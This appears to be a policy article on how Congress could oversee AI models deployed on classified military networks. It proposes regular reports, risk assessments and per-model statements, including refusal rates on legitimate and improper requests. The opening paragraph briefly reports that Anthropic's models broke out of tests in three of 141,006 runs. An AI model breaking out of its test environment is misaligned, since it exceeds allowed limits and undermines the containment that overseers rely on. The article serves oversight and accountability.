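Members of Congress can ask companies for information, but they don't always get it. After Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken out of tests, Rep. Casar's office sent a follow-up letter listing questions the company had "failed to fully answer". One was whether there were any incidents beyond the three Anthropic had found in a review of 141,006 test runs. Those runs belonged to Anthropic, which was free to discuss them. For a classified model, a company could truthfully answer that it doesn't have the records or isn't allowed to discuss them.

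Regular reports would work better than letters. Since 2025 the Pentagon has had to tell the defence committees whenever it waives its review of an autonomous weapon. Toh and Ayoub recommend building on a bill from Senator Peter Welch that would require yearly risk assessments of the Pentagon's AI. They also want a commission to study whether it is safe to use the same models for commercial and military purposes, and whether military-only models would be safer.

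Congress could also require a short unclassified statement for every language model on a classified network. It would name the public model that the company adapted for military use, say how much more or less often the military version refuses legitimate and improper requests, and count the faults that users had reported and the company had fixed. Anthropic has already published some of this information for Claude Gov. The statement should also name the official who approved the model's installation, because a company can currently say it no longer controls the model, and the Pentagon can say it didn't train the model.
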